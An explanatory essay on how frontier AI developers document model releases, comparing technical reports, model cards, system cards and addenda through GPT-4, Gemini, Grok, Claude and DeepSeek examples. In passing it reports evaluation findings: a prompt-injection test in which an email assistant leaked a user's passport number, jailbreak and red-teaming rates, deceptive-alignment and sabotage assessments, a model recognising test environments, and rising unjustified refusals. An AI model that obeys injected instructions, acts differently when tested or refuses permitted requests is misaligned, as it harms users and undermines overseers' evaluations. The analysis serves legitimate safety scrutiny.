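# Technical reports, model cards, system cards and addenda: the documents that accompany frontier AI releases

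## The five kinds of document and how to tell them apart

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as GPT-4 in 2023 or Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Developers and laws define the threshold differently. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI releases a frontier model, it may publish a technical report, a model card, a system card, an addendum to an earlier card, a separate report on severe risks, several of these, or nothing. These documents are the main public record of how safe a developer believes its model is and the evidence for that belief. The developer usually runs the tests, writes the document and chooses what to include. Anthropic, for example, ran all the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 except those it credits to outside testers.

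### What happens at a release, and who reads about it

The work these documents describe begins long before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists that month, eventually more than 50, to look for its weaknesses. Over the following months, the company trained the model to refuse certain requests and built software to detect abuse. It was still testing the launch version for weaknesses in-house on 10 March 2023, the month of the release. A chart in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) divides this kind of work into design and first training, further training and alignment, evaluations before deployment, and monitoring afterwards. The chart lists the system card as one of several transparency measures, alongside academic publications, a web page of safety test results, and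 reports on enforcement and on threats.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a baseline safety evaluation, which is a routine test of everyday harms. xAI sent Grok several thousand prompts that violate the company's safety policy, and a second model judged whether Grok had helped or refused. Other baseline safety evaluations use jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) or check how a model answers users in distress. There are also evaluations that test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

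Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to make harm less likely. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Others surround it, such as filters on what users type, limits on who gets access, and monitoring for abuse. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they call for stronger safeguards.

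People have never quite agreed on who should read the results. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked for views and collected the answers in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was thinking of a model's prospective users, the Association for Computing Machinery of experts, Mozilla of regulators starting an investigation, and the US Chamber of Commerce of the "average person". Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, said that long cards were very important but did not serve users or people affected by AI systems. Google's *Model Cards* page says the cards are mainly for developers and other technical readers, but that companies, regulators and end users can still learn something from them.

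A company that builds a product on a model needs to know its limits and permitted uses. A researcher needs to know the conditions of each test, because scores are hard to compare without them. A regulator wants to know whether the developer found a severe risk and, if so, how it responded. Most users probably read none of these documents and depend on journalists and researchers who do.

### What each kind describes

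The subject of a document separates the kinds better than its length or its layout does.

A technical report is written as a research paper about a training project. It describes how a developer built a model or a family of models and how well the result performs, though some reports omit key details of the training. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023 but, as NTIA points out, declined to disclose the model's size, its hardware, its training compute or how the company assembled the training data.

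A model card is a short, structured summary of one model that covers its data, intended uses, limitations, test results and safety checks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page defines them as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation, and lists them by date of publication or latest update. Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash each have their own card, all dated between May and September 2026. More detail is often in a longer technical report.

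A system card is a long safety document that describes a model as people will use it, including the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI explains that it often takes "the system level of analysis", which includes usage policies, access controls and monitoring. How dangerous a model is depends partly on who can use it and what safeguards are in place, so a description of the model alone leaves out part of the risk. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card runs to more than 200 pages.

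An addendum supplements an earlier card to cover a change, often a point release (an updated version of an existing model) or a specialised variant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists the document for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. The addendum relies on the earlier card for whatever it doesn't cover, so readers need both for a full account of GPT-6.1 Terra.

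The remaining kind of document covers a risk and takes two forms. A framework report gives one model's results under the developer's safety framework. A risk report uses evidence to argue how large a severe risk is, for one model or several. Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Sabotage here means the model working against the people it serves. The report for Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February 2026, after the model's launch.

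| Kind | Subject | Typical length | When it appears | What it leans on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | A training project | Dozens of pages, sometimes about 100 | At release or later | Research benchmarks and earlier papers | *GPT-4 Technical Report*, March 2023 |
| Model card | A model | A few pages | At release, with later updates | A technical report, where one exists | Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated 19 February 2026 |
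| System card | A deployed system | From about 20 to over 200 pages | At release, with later corrections | The developer's safety framework and earlier cards | Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Addendum | A change | Usually much shorter than the original card | With the new version or variant | The original card | OpenAI's addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, 2026 |
| Framework report or risk report | A risk | Varies with the number of risks and models | At release or after it | The safety framework and the model's own card | Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, 10 February 2026 |

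One file can hold two kinds of document. OpenAI (2023) included "an extensive system card" after the appendix of the GPT-4 technical report and also issued the card separately, with page numbers that still start at 41. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *GPT-4* counted 98 pages in the report and 60 in the card, and found the duplication "pretty confusing". Google similarly attached the model card for PaLM 2, an earlier language model, to that model's technical report.

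### Where the names come from

The model card is the oldest of the named formats. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They gave example cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments, and were mainly concerned about models that work well on average but badly for some groups of people. Their template predates general-purpose AI and, according to *EvalCards* (2025), has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Meta introduced its first system card in February 2022, for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding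 how AI systems work* (2022) explains that such a product usually combines several models, and that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one place and recommend posts in another, so a card for each model does not describe the whole system. In its GPT-4 system card of March 2023, OpenAI credited model cards and Meta's system cards as precedents, along with its own *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations* of April 2022, on an image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) also calls that 2022 document a system card, so by its own count OpenAI published its first one about a year before GPT-4's.

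### Why the title is a poor guide

These names have no standard definitions, and developers use them loosely. xAI put "System Card" on the cover of its eight-page Grok 4.20 document, dated 7 April 2026, but began the second paragraph of the introduction with "In this model card".

Anthropic has also mixed up the two terms. In the change log at the front of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, the entry for 6 February 2026 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13. The entry for 10 February refers to a commitment in "the Opus 4.5 model card", but the body of the text attributes the same commitment to the Opus 4.5 system card. The inconsistency is minor, but it suggests that Anthropic treats the two names as near-synonyms.

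OpenAI's use of the terms in late 2026 is more consistent. Its list has a "model card" for a classifier that only recognises images of child sexual abuse, and "system cards" for general models and for products such as an image generator. The distinction makes sense, because a classifier is a component and ChatGPT is a service with many components, but it does not carry over to other companies. Google DeepMind uses "model card" for everything on its list, from Gemini 4 Argon down to small open models, and Meta's *System cards* page uses "system card" for public explanations of how feed ranking or text generation works. OpenAI's list also has an entry, "GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update", whose title does not identify the kind of document.

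Even when a developer keeps the same name for a document, later versions can contain less information. Meta's model card for its first LLaMA language model gave the share of training data from each source, but NTIA found considerably less detail in the card for Llama 2. The agency complained more broadly that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

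### A test by content

Four questions will place most documents, whatever the cover says.

1. What is the subject: a training project, a model, a deployed system, a change to an earlier model, or a risk?
2. Which results are new, in the sense that the developer got them by testing this model?
3. What has the developer carried over from earlier work?
4. Does the document state a decision about release, and the grounds for it?

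The third question needs care because developers carry material over in several ways, and some leave the reader more to check. Reusing a test is harmless and often helpful, since it makes two models comparable. Reusing a result gives weaker evidence than a new test. A proxy result is a test result from one model or setting that the developer takes to hold for another that it did not test, and it is only as good as the similarity between the two. A cross-reference points to an earlier document instead of giving the information. That information may be sound, but the reader has to find it and check that it still applies.

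The document for Grok 4.20, for example, covers one model, with its intended uses, a short paragraph on training data, test results and a few safeguards. Most of the results are new. The model almost never complied with harmful requests in ordinary chat, but xAI reports a violation rate of 30 percent on AgentHarm, a set of explicitly malicious tasks for AI agents. xAI reused the refusal test from the earlier Grok 4 card but gives a new score.

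The model can also run in a multi-agent mode, but xAI tested dangerous capabilities only in single-agent mode, so those scores are at best proxies for the multi-agent version. xAI also left out the multi-agent score on a test of dishonesty, explaining that the test requires changes to the model's standing instructions that interfere with each sub-agent's instructions.

On the decision to release Grok 4.20, xAI writes that with safeguards it does not consider the model to pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models". The test results give this judgement some support, but xAI does not say who made the decision or what result would have changed it. Judged by its content, the document is a model card with a few features of a system card.

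Applying the same questions to the Claude Opus 4.6 document leads to a different answer. Its subject is a deployed system, and the results come from the publicly available version unless otherwise noted. For many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic instead reports the highest score among versions from the training process, which errs on the side of caution. The document carries over little material from earlier ones. For details of extended thinking mode, it refers readers to Anthropic's earlier system cards without naming one.

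The document sets out the release decision explicitly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive chose the company's AI Safety Level 3 protections after specialist teams submitted reports and an internal review team criticised them. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores on automated AI research had roughly reached the threshold below which Anthropic could easily have ruled out the next level, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its own staff. Because Anthropic disclosed this, readers can judge the basis for the decision, which some may find weak.

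Some documents fall between two kinds. The introduction to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says that the core safeguards rest on the same foundations as those of ChatGPT Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. The document is fairly called a system card because it covers a whole product, but part of its case for safety is carried over from the earlier version, as it would be in an addendum. Readers of such a card should check whether it reports a new test of each carried-over safeguard on the new version.

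When one file contains two documents, each needs to be classified separately. The first 40 pages or so of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describe a training project and withhold most of its details. The next 60 describe a deployed system, and a reader who stopped at the appendix would miss most of the safety testing.

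## Technical reports written like research papers

Technical reports are written mainly for people who build models and want to know how the developer designed and trained the model, which ideas were new, and how it compares with competing models. Most reports therefore have the parts of a machine-learning paper: architecture, training data and method, benchmark results, ablations (experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributes) and usually something about safety. Developers give these parts very different amounts of space, and safety coverage ranges from half of the main text to no section of its own.

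### The usual parts

These reports normally describe the model's architecture first. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) spends much of *DeepSeek-V4*, its report on two open-weight models, explaining how the network works. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek wanted both models to handle a million tokens at a time. At that length, attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, requires a great deal of computation, so DeepSeek combined two forms of it that require less. One compresses the record of earlier tokens and uses only a selection from it. The other compresses the record much further and uses all of it. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs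 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for earlier tokens.

The explanation is detailed enough for another team to try the ideas. DeepSeek found, for instance, that an existing way of widening the connections between layers often made training unstable. It fixed this by constraining the matrix that mixes those connections, so that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. This stops the signal from growing as it passes through the layers. DeepSeek gives the equations, the algorithm and the number of iterations used.

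The part on training covers data and method. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and finally taught a single model to imitate the specialists. Data gets much less space than method. DeepSeek's section on constructing the data fits on one page, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has a single paragraph, which gives the types of data and the cutoff dates but no quantities.

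Benchmark tables compare a model's scores with those of its rivals. DeepSeek concluded from its own table that V4-Pro trails the leading frontier models by roughly three to six months. These comparisons are less exact than they look. Google warns that the scores it quotes for other companies' models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, are not directly comparable, because they come from those companies, which used different software around the model.

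Ablations help explain a result. An independent developer had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue and, for one stretch, removed all images from its input. The model played about as well without them, which suggests that it was relying on a text description of the game and hardly using the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares exam results before and after GPT-4 learned from human feedback. Average scores on multiple-choice questions were about the same, so the exam ability seems to have come mainly from the earlier training on text.

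Technical reports also credit contributors, as research papers do. OpenAI lists its staff by task, including a group for "training run babysitting" and the two leads of the system card. The bibliography of *PACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, credits more than 100 people for Moonshot AI's report on its Kimi K2.5 model.

These conventions don't require a developer to explain why it released a model or to list the safeguards around it. Reviewers of research papers check whether the evidence supports the claims, and a report can meet that standard without discussing whether the company should have launched the product.

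### GPT-4: a paper with a system card attached

The GPT-4 report looks like a research paper but omits much of the method. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that the training data was partly public and partly licensed, and that human feedback then shaped the model's behaviour. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding the rest. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

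OpenAI disclosed more about how it forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the model's error at predicting the next token, C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the error that more computation would not remove. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, and it recorded these predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

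OpenAI argued that such forecasts could improve decisions about safety, because a developer would know roughly what a model can do before training it. But the report includes the formula without the fitted constants, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

Safety takes up about three of the 14 pages before the credits. OpenAI explains one technique there in some depth. A version of GPT-4 uses a rubric written by people to classify each response as, for example, a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. Training then rewards the model being trained for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. According to OpenAI, its safety work made GPT-4 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard test of toxic text, the rate of toxic output fell from 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5 to 0.73 percent for GPT-4.

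The main report acknowledges that jailbreaks still work, but refers readers to the attached system card for examples and more on GPT-4's limitations. The card discusses individual failures much more openly. An appendix shows answers from an early version beside those from the launch version, and OpenAI notes that some of the launch answers are "still not completely ideal". When a tester asked for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race, the launch version warned that the topic was controversial and then wrote the program.

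OpenAI still issues system cards as separate documents, including the one for GPT-6 Astra.

### Gemini 2.5: half the main text on safety

Google's report on Gemini 2.5, dated 17 June 2025, is 70 pages long. About 20 of those pages (17 to 37) cover safety, which is around half of the main text and well over twice the eight pages on architecture, data and training. The format therefore allows a long safety section, and developers who write a short one choose to do so.

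The safety pages begin with everyday harms, for which Google compares each model's rate of content policy violations with that of an earlier Gemini. For 2.5 Pro, violations fell by 0.9 percent on English text and rose by 1.8 percent when the input was an image. Google's reviewers judged nearly all the flagged answers to be false alarms or minor. The table omits the underlying rates, so readers cannot judge how large either change is.

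In automated red teaming, some Gemini models write attack prompts and keep adjusting them to draw out bad answers, while other Gemini models evaluate the results. Under these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a violation rate of 24.3 percent on dangerous content, compared with 43.5 percent for 1.5 Pro.

The other set concerns prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google simulated an assistant that could summarise and send email, and the attacker's message told it to pass on the user's passport number. Google tried three methods of writing such messages and reported the best result for each. Across 500 scenarios, 2.5 Pro leaked the number 61.4, 63.8 and 30.8 percent of the time. These rates are all lower than 1.5 Pro's, but they are high for anything with access to a real inbox. Google also writes that 2.5 Pro is less resilient than the smaller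 2.5 Flash, which is true for two of the methods, but Flash did worse on the third, at 53.6 percent.

Google's final checks on everyday harms use prompts that the development team never sees, which helps keep the team from tuning the model to those prompts. The report has almost no numbers for these checks. For example, Google writes that the Gemini 2.5 models met or improved on the launch thresholds for child safety, but it doesn't give the thresholds.

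About nine pages of the report cover severe risks. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. It tested 2.5 Pro in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment, meaning a model's ability to undermine human control by stealth. Google concluded that the model reached no critical level, though it crossed the alert threshold for giving significant help with high-impact cyberattacks. On tests of key hacking skills, 2.5 Pro solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced professional. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once in up to 50 attempts.

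On machine-learning research tasks, the model's best attempts scored between 50 and 125 percent of the best human-written solutions. This did not trigger an alert because Google had set the threshold above human performance. Google reasoned that AI systems should match people especially easily on these tasks because they are short and need little background. Some readers will find the threshold too generous, and they can use the scores and Google's reasoning to argue against it.

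A model card of a few pages can give the verdicts but has little room for this kind of detail, which sometimes changes the verdict. Google's summary table marks the critical level for speeding up AI development as "not reached", but five pages later the answer is "Likely no". Google explains that it had no dedicated test for that level and inferred the result from a related one.

The report gives less detail about outside testing. Google had independent groups examine the model and writes that some produced quantitative reports, but it does not name the groups or include their figures. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews test results and informs release decisions, but the report does not record what the council concluded about Gemini 2.5 or what result would have stopped the launch.

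Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon do not establish whether a technical report on either generation exists or will follow. The Gemini 2.5 report came out well after people had begun using early versions of that model, so a later report is possible.

### Open-weight developers and the missing safety section

DeepSeek's report, by contrast, has roughly 30 pages on architecture, computing infrastructure and training, and about nine on benchmarks and real-world tasks. Its table of contents has no section on safety.

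| Report | Architecture and training | Safety | Severe-risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 3 pages, mostly on forecasting | About 3 pages, plus a system card of about 60 | Probing by outside experts, with details in the card |
| Gemini 2.5, June 2025 | 8 pages | About 20 pages | Tests in four areas, with scores |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | About 30 pages | No section in the table of contents | No section in the table of contents |

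DeepSeek may have run safety tests despite the missing section, but a reader who wants to know whether V4-Pro could help someone make a biological weapon has no obvious place to look. That question is more pressing for an open-weight model than for one available only through the developer's service, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take it back.

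Other open-weight developers publish reports in this form, though they may give each topic a different amount of space. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, cites Moonshot's Kimi K2 report and the Alibaba Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* alongside ordinary academic papers. Researchers evidently treat these reports as part of the scientific literature, which gives developers a reason to write for that audience.

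Safety material can also arrive later. In January 2025, DeepSeek posted the preprint *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Eight months later, on 17 September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reportedly with a supplement on safety.

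### How well the form works as a safety record

The main argument for the technical report is that other people can check it. Few organisations could afford to repeat a training run on 33 trillion tokens, but many can try DeepSeek's attention method on a smaller model and see whether it saves as much computation as DeepSeek claims. Because the weights are public, they can also run safety tests that DeepSeek did not report. Google keeps its models closed but lists the exact identifier of each one it tested, so outsiders can repeat many of the benchmarks as long as Google keeps those versions available. They can check much less of the GPT-4 report.

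Another advantage is that these reports can be peer reviewed, as the one on DeepSeek-R1, a leading model, was. Journal reviewers can insist that a developer add missing methods or fix weak evidence, which no one outside the company can do when it simply posts a file. The drawback is that most decisions about whether to use a model, or how to regulate it, will be made before an eight-month journal review ends.

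Technical reports tend to come late, even without peer review. The Pokémon experiment began on 28 March 2025 with an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than eleven weeks before the date on Google's report, so anyone using the model during those weeks had no report to consult.

Another problem is that the report gives much better evidence for 2.5 Pro than for the other three models it introduces, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google publishes one report per model family, but its conclusions on severe risk here are about 2.5 Pro, and no outside group had done safety testing on any of the Flash models when the report came out. Google presumably reasons that a weaker model in the same family is less dangerous. That is plausible for biological weapons, but the prompt-injection results suggest it isn't true of every risk, since one attack method worked better on the smaller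 model.

Even for 2.5 Pro, the tests cover several versions. Google ran its deceptive-alignment tests on the 03-25 preview. The outside testers had access to the 05-06 preview but not to the final candidate. The summary table of severe-risk results covers versions up to 06-05, while Google's conclusion extends to version 06-17. Some of the evidence about the version people ended up using therefore comes from tests of earlier versions.

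Google partly addresses this by setting its alert thresholds low enough that a model below one is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Small changes between versions should therefore not matter much. The margin was smallest in cybersecurity, where 2.5 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold. Google responded by testing more often, and it reports that no model reached the critical level in those tests.

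## Short model cards

A model card covers a single model and is short enough to publish at release, so it can avoid the late publication and thin evidence on smaller models that weakened the Gemini 2.5 report. Google DeepMind lists 16 Gemini cards dated between February and November 2026. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card is dated 13 August, 23 days after the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. Google can publish this quickly partly because each new card leaves out much of what an earlier card contains.

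### The Gemini 3.7 Flash card, field by field

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has 20 fields under seven headings, starting with basic information for customers. The model accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video, and produces up to 64,000 tokens of text. People can use it through six channels, including Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, an interface for programmers. Google attributes the gains over earlier models partly to "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation" but doesn't explain what those improvements are.

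The longest field is a table of 18 benchmarks, with scores for Gemini 3.6 Flash and three competing models. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, the new model scored 65.3 percent, up from 48.6 percent for 3.6 Flash but below the 69.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Google also includes a test of office work on which its model trails all three competitors. The table is probably the most useful part of the card for a company choosing a model.

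The limitations field mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and continuing work on jailbreak resistance. It also gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that the model's knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains.

Specialists from outside the development team did the human red teaming. Google reports that 3.7 Flash met its launch thresholds for child safety, did at least as well as 3.6 Flash on content policies, and raised "no egregious concerns". It gives no thresholds or numbers for these results, and the cards for 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 Flash contain almost the same sentences.

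Eight of the 20 fields refer the reader to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for architecture, training data, data processing, hardware, software, acceptable use, the approach to safety evaluation, and safety policies. These fields contain nothing else about the model except, in some of them, that Google based it on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Where the cross-references lead

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) has the same eight gaps and refers readers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026), which refers them to *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025). That card describes the hardware and software, but for the other six fields readers have to go on to *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025). The chain ends there because Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model. Anyone who wants to know the acceptable uses of Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore has to open five cards.

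| Field | Card with the information | What the reader finds there |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Gemini 3 Pro, four cards back | A Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token; no size |
| Training data | Gemini 3 Pro, four cards back | Types and sources of data, including web pages, licensed data, user data and AI-generated data; no quantities |
| Data processing | Gemini 3 Pro, four cards back | Removal of duplicates, plus filters for safety and quality |
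| Hardware and software | Gemini 3 Flash, three cards back | Google's own chips and two named software tools |
| Acceptable use | Gemini 3 Pro, four cards back | Google's policy on prohibited uses, with four examples |
| Approach to safety evaluation | Gemini 3 Pro, four cards back | Four kinds of test and review |
| Safety policies | Gemini 3 Pro, four cards back | Six kinds of content that the model should not produce |

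Some of this probably still holds for 3.7 Flash. Google's policy on prohibited uses applies across its AI products, and the six kinds of forbidden content, from hate speech to medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, are unlikely to change from month to month.

For training data, however, the cross-reference leads to a description that is true of Gemini 3 Pro but incomplete for 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and 3.7 Flash has one of March 2026, so Google must have trained the newer model on later material, which no card in the chain describes.

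The architecture entry raises a similar doubt. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, so the two networks presumably differ, perhaps in size, but the Flash cards don't explain how.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, extends the chain by referring readers to the 3.7 Flash card for the same eight fields. The description of the training data is now five cards back. The entry on acceptable use still has the old model's name in it, and sends readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for the acceptable use of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini 3 Flash card has a similar mistake, with an image model named in its entry on training data. These mistakes are harmless, but they suggest that staff copy text from card to card without checking it closely.

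### A safety table that gives only changes

Google publishes an actual score for every capability benchmark, but for content safety, as in the Gemini 2.5 report, it publishes only the change from an earlier model. Google DeepMind compares 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash on five automated tests:

- Text safety went up by 1.17 percentage points. Lower is better, so this is slightly worse.
- Safety in other languages improved by 0.48 points.
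- Safety with images did not change.
- The tone of refusals got worse by 0.47 points.
- Unjustified refusals, in which the model turns down a request it could safely answer, rose by 0.84 points.

Google says the model "performs similarly" to its predecessor. Staff again judged nearly all the flagged answers to be false alarms or not egregious.

Whether 1.17 points matters depends on the starting level. Google doesn't define the unit, but it is presumably the share of answers that violate content policy. A reader might hope to work out the level by adding up the changes in successive cards. Let *r* be the rate for Gemini 3 Flash, in percent. The next three cards give changes of −3.9, −1.35 and +1.17 points, so the rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash would be

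*r* − 3.9 − 1.35 + 1.17 = *r* − 4.08.

None of these cards gives *r*. The Gemini 3 Flash card has only another change, of −3.1 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two invented starting levels show how much this matters:

| Model | Published change in points | Rate if Gemini 3 Flash was at 6% | Rate if Gemini 3 Flash was at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | (start) | 6.00% | 30.00% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.9 | 2.10% | 26.10% |
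| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.35 | 0.75% | 24.75% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.17 | 1.92% | 25.92% |

Both columns fit the published changes exactly. In the column with the low starting rate, policy violations more than doubled between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash but remained rare. In the column with the high starting rate, they were common throughout and rose by about a twentieth. Because a rate can't be negative, the rate for 3.7 Flash must be at least 1.17 percent, but the published changes don't narrow it further.

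Google keeps changing the tests, so finding a starting level in an older document would not solve the problem. Google warns in each card that the results come from improved evaluations and "are not directly comparable" with those in previous cards. Adding the changes works only if 3.6 Flash would get the same score on the July and August tests. Suppose it scored 0.75 percent in July but 5 percent on a harder set of prompts in August. The published change of +1.17 would then put 3.7 Flash at 6.17 percent, and the sum in the table would be wrong by more than four points.

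Small changes in the same direction are therefore hard to interpret. Unjustified refusals rose by 0.8 points in 3.5 Flash, 0.25 in 3.6, 0.84 in 3.7 and 1.1 in 3.8, and Google described them as low each time. The four rises total almost three points, but nobody outside Google can tell whether refusals really increased that much. On safety in languages other than English, Google DeepMind calls the 5.4-point rise in 3.8 Flash a slight regression. 3.6 Flash had improved by almost the same amount, 5.45 points.

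The baseline for the tone score in the 3.7 Flash table is unclear. The column heading names 3.6 Flash, but a footnote describes the score as a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from the 3.5 Flash card, where Gemini 3 Flash was the right baseline.

Publishing changes can be useful to customers who already use 3.6 Flash, since they mainly want to know whether the new version is worse. A violation rate on deliberately difficult prompts is also a poor guide to ordinary use. But new customers and people comparing Gemini with another company's model can't use familiarity with 3.6 Flash as a baseline.

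### Verdicts on severe risk

The last field of the 3.7 Flash card reports results under the April 2026 version of Google's safety framework. Its table has a row for each of seven thresholds, five of which are critical capability levels and two "tracked" levels, a term the card doesn't explain. Each row gives the verdict "not reached" and a short reason, though two thresholds on AI research share a reason.

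Google had experts try to get help from the model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gave modest uplift, meaning extra help beyond what people could find on the web. Some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the critical level itself, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get some of the details.

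The model also reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google reports this in one sentence, without a score. The column of verdicts doesn't show either alert.

The weapons alert is a change from February, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) placed that model below the same kind of threshold. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card doesn't establish whether the newer model is more dangerous or whether Google changed its tests or thresholds in the meantime.

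The cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash don't settle the question either, because their conclusions about weapons rely on test results from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had also relied on another model's results for Gemini 3 Flash, which it could say was less capable than the model tested. By July it could no longer say that, because 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in its card. Google DeepMind argued instead that 3.6 Flash was not materially more capable in the areas covered by the company's framework.

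One of those areas is machine-learning research, and the benchmark table in the same card includes MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9 percent on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.6 percent. The gap doesn't refute Google's claim, because Google's cards for the Pro models cite a different test for this threshold, but the card should have explained it.

Google used a proxy again in September, when it relied on the 3.7 Flash results for 3.8 Flash. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card notes that an alert threshold gives reassurance about later models when the tested model stays below it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had crossed two alert thresholds, so Google had no such reassurance on weapons or cyberattacks. For this reason, Google reported additional tests on cyberattacks for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, but for 3.8 Flash it reports only that its assessments found no meaningful new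 capabilities.

According to Google's model card, 3.7 Flash can recognise a testing environment but can't get around the restrictions there. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which could make the other results in the card less reliable. The card doesn't discuss whether this happened.

The 3.7 Flash card also does not explicitly state a decision to release the model. But in the Gemini 3 Flash card, Google wrote that it had judged the model acceptable for deployment under the criteria in its framework. The 3.7 Flash card links to a separate framework report for more detail.

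### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

In the eight-page Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. There was no predecessor's card to refer to, so every field has content. The severe-risk table includes some results. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests and none of 13 in a newer set. It also solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 on stealth.

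The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is nine pages long, even though it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for many fields. Its severe-risk table gives longer reasons. For instance, the table reports that in one machine-learning task the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The table for 3.7 Flash has more rows than either of these but no test scores.

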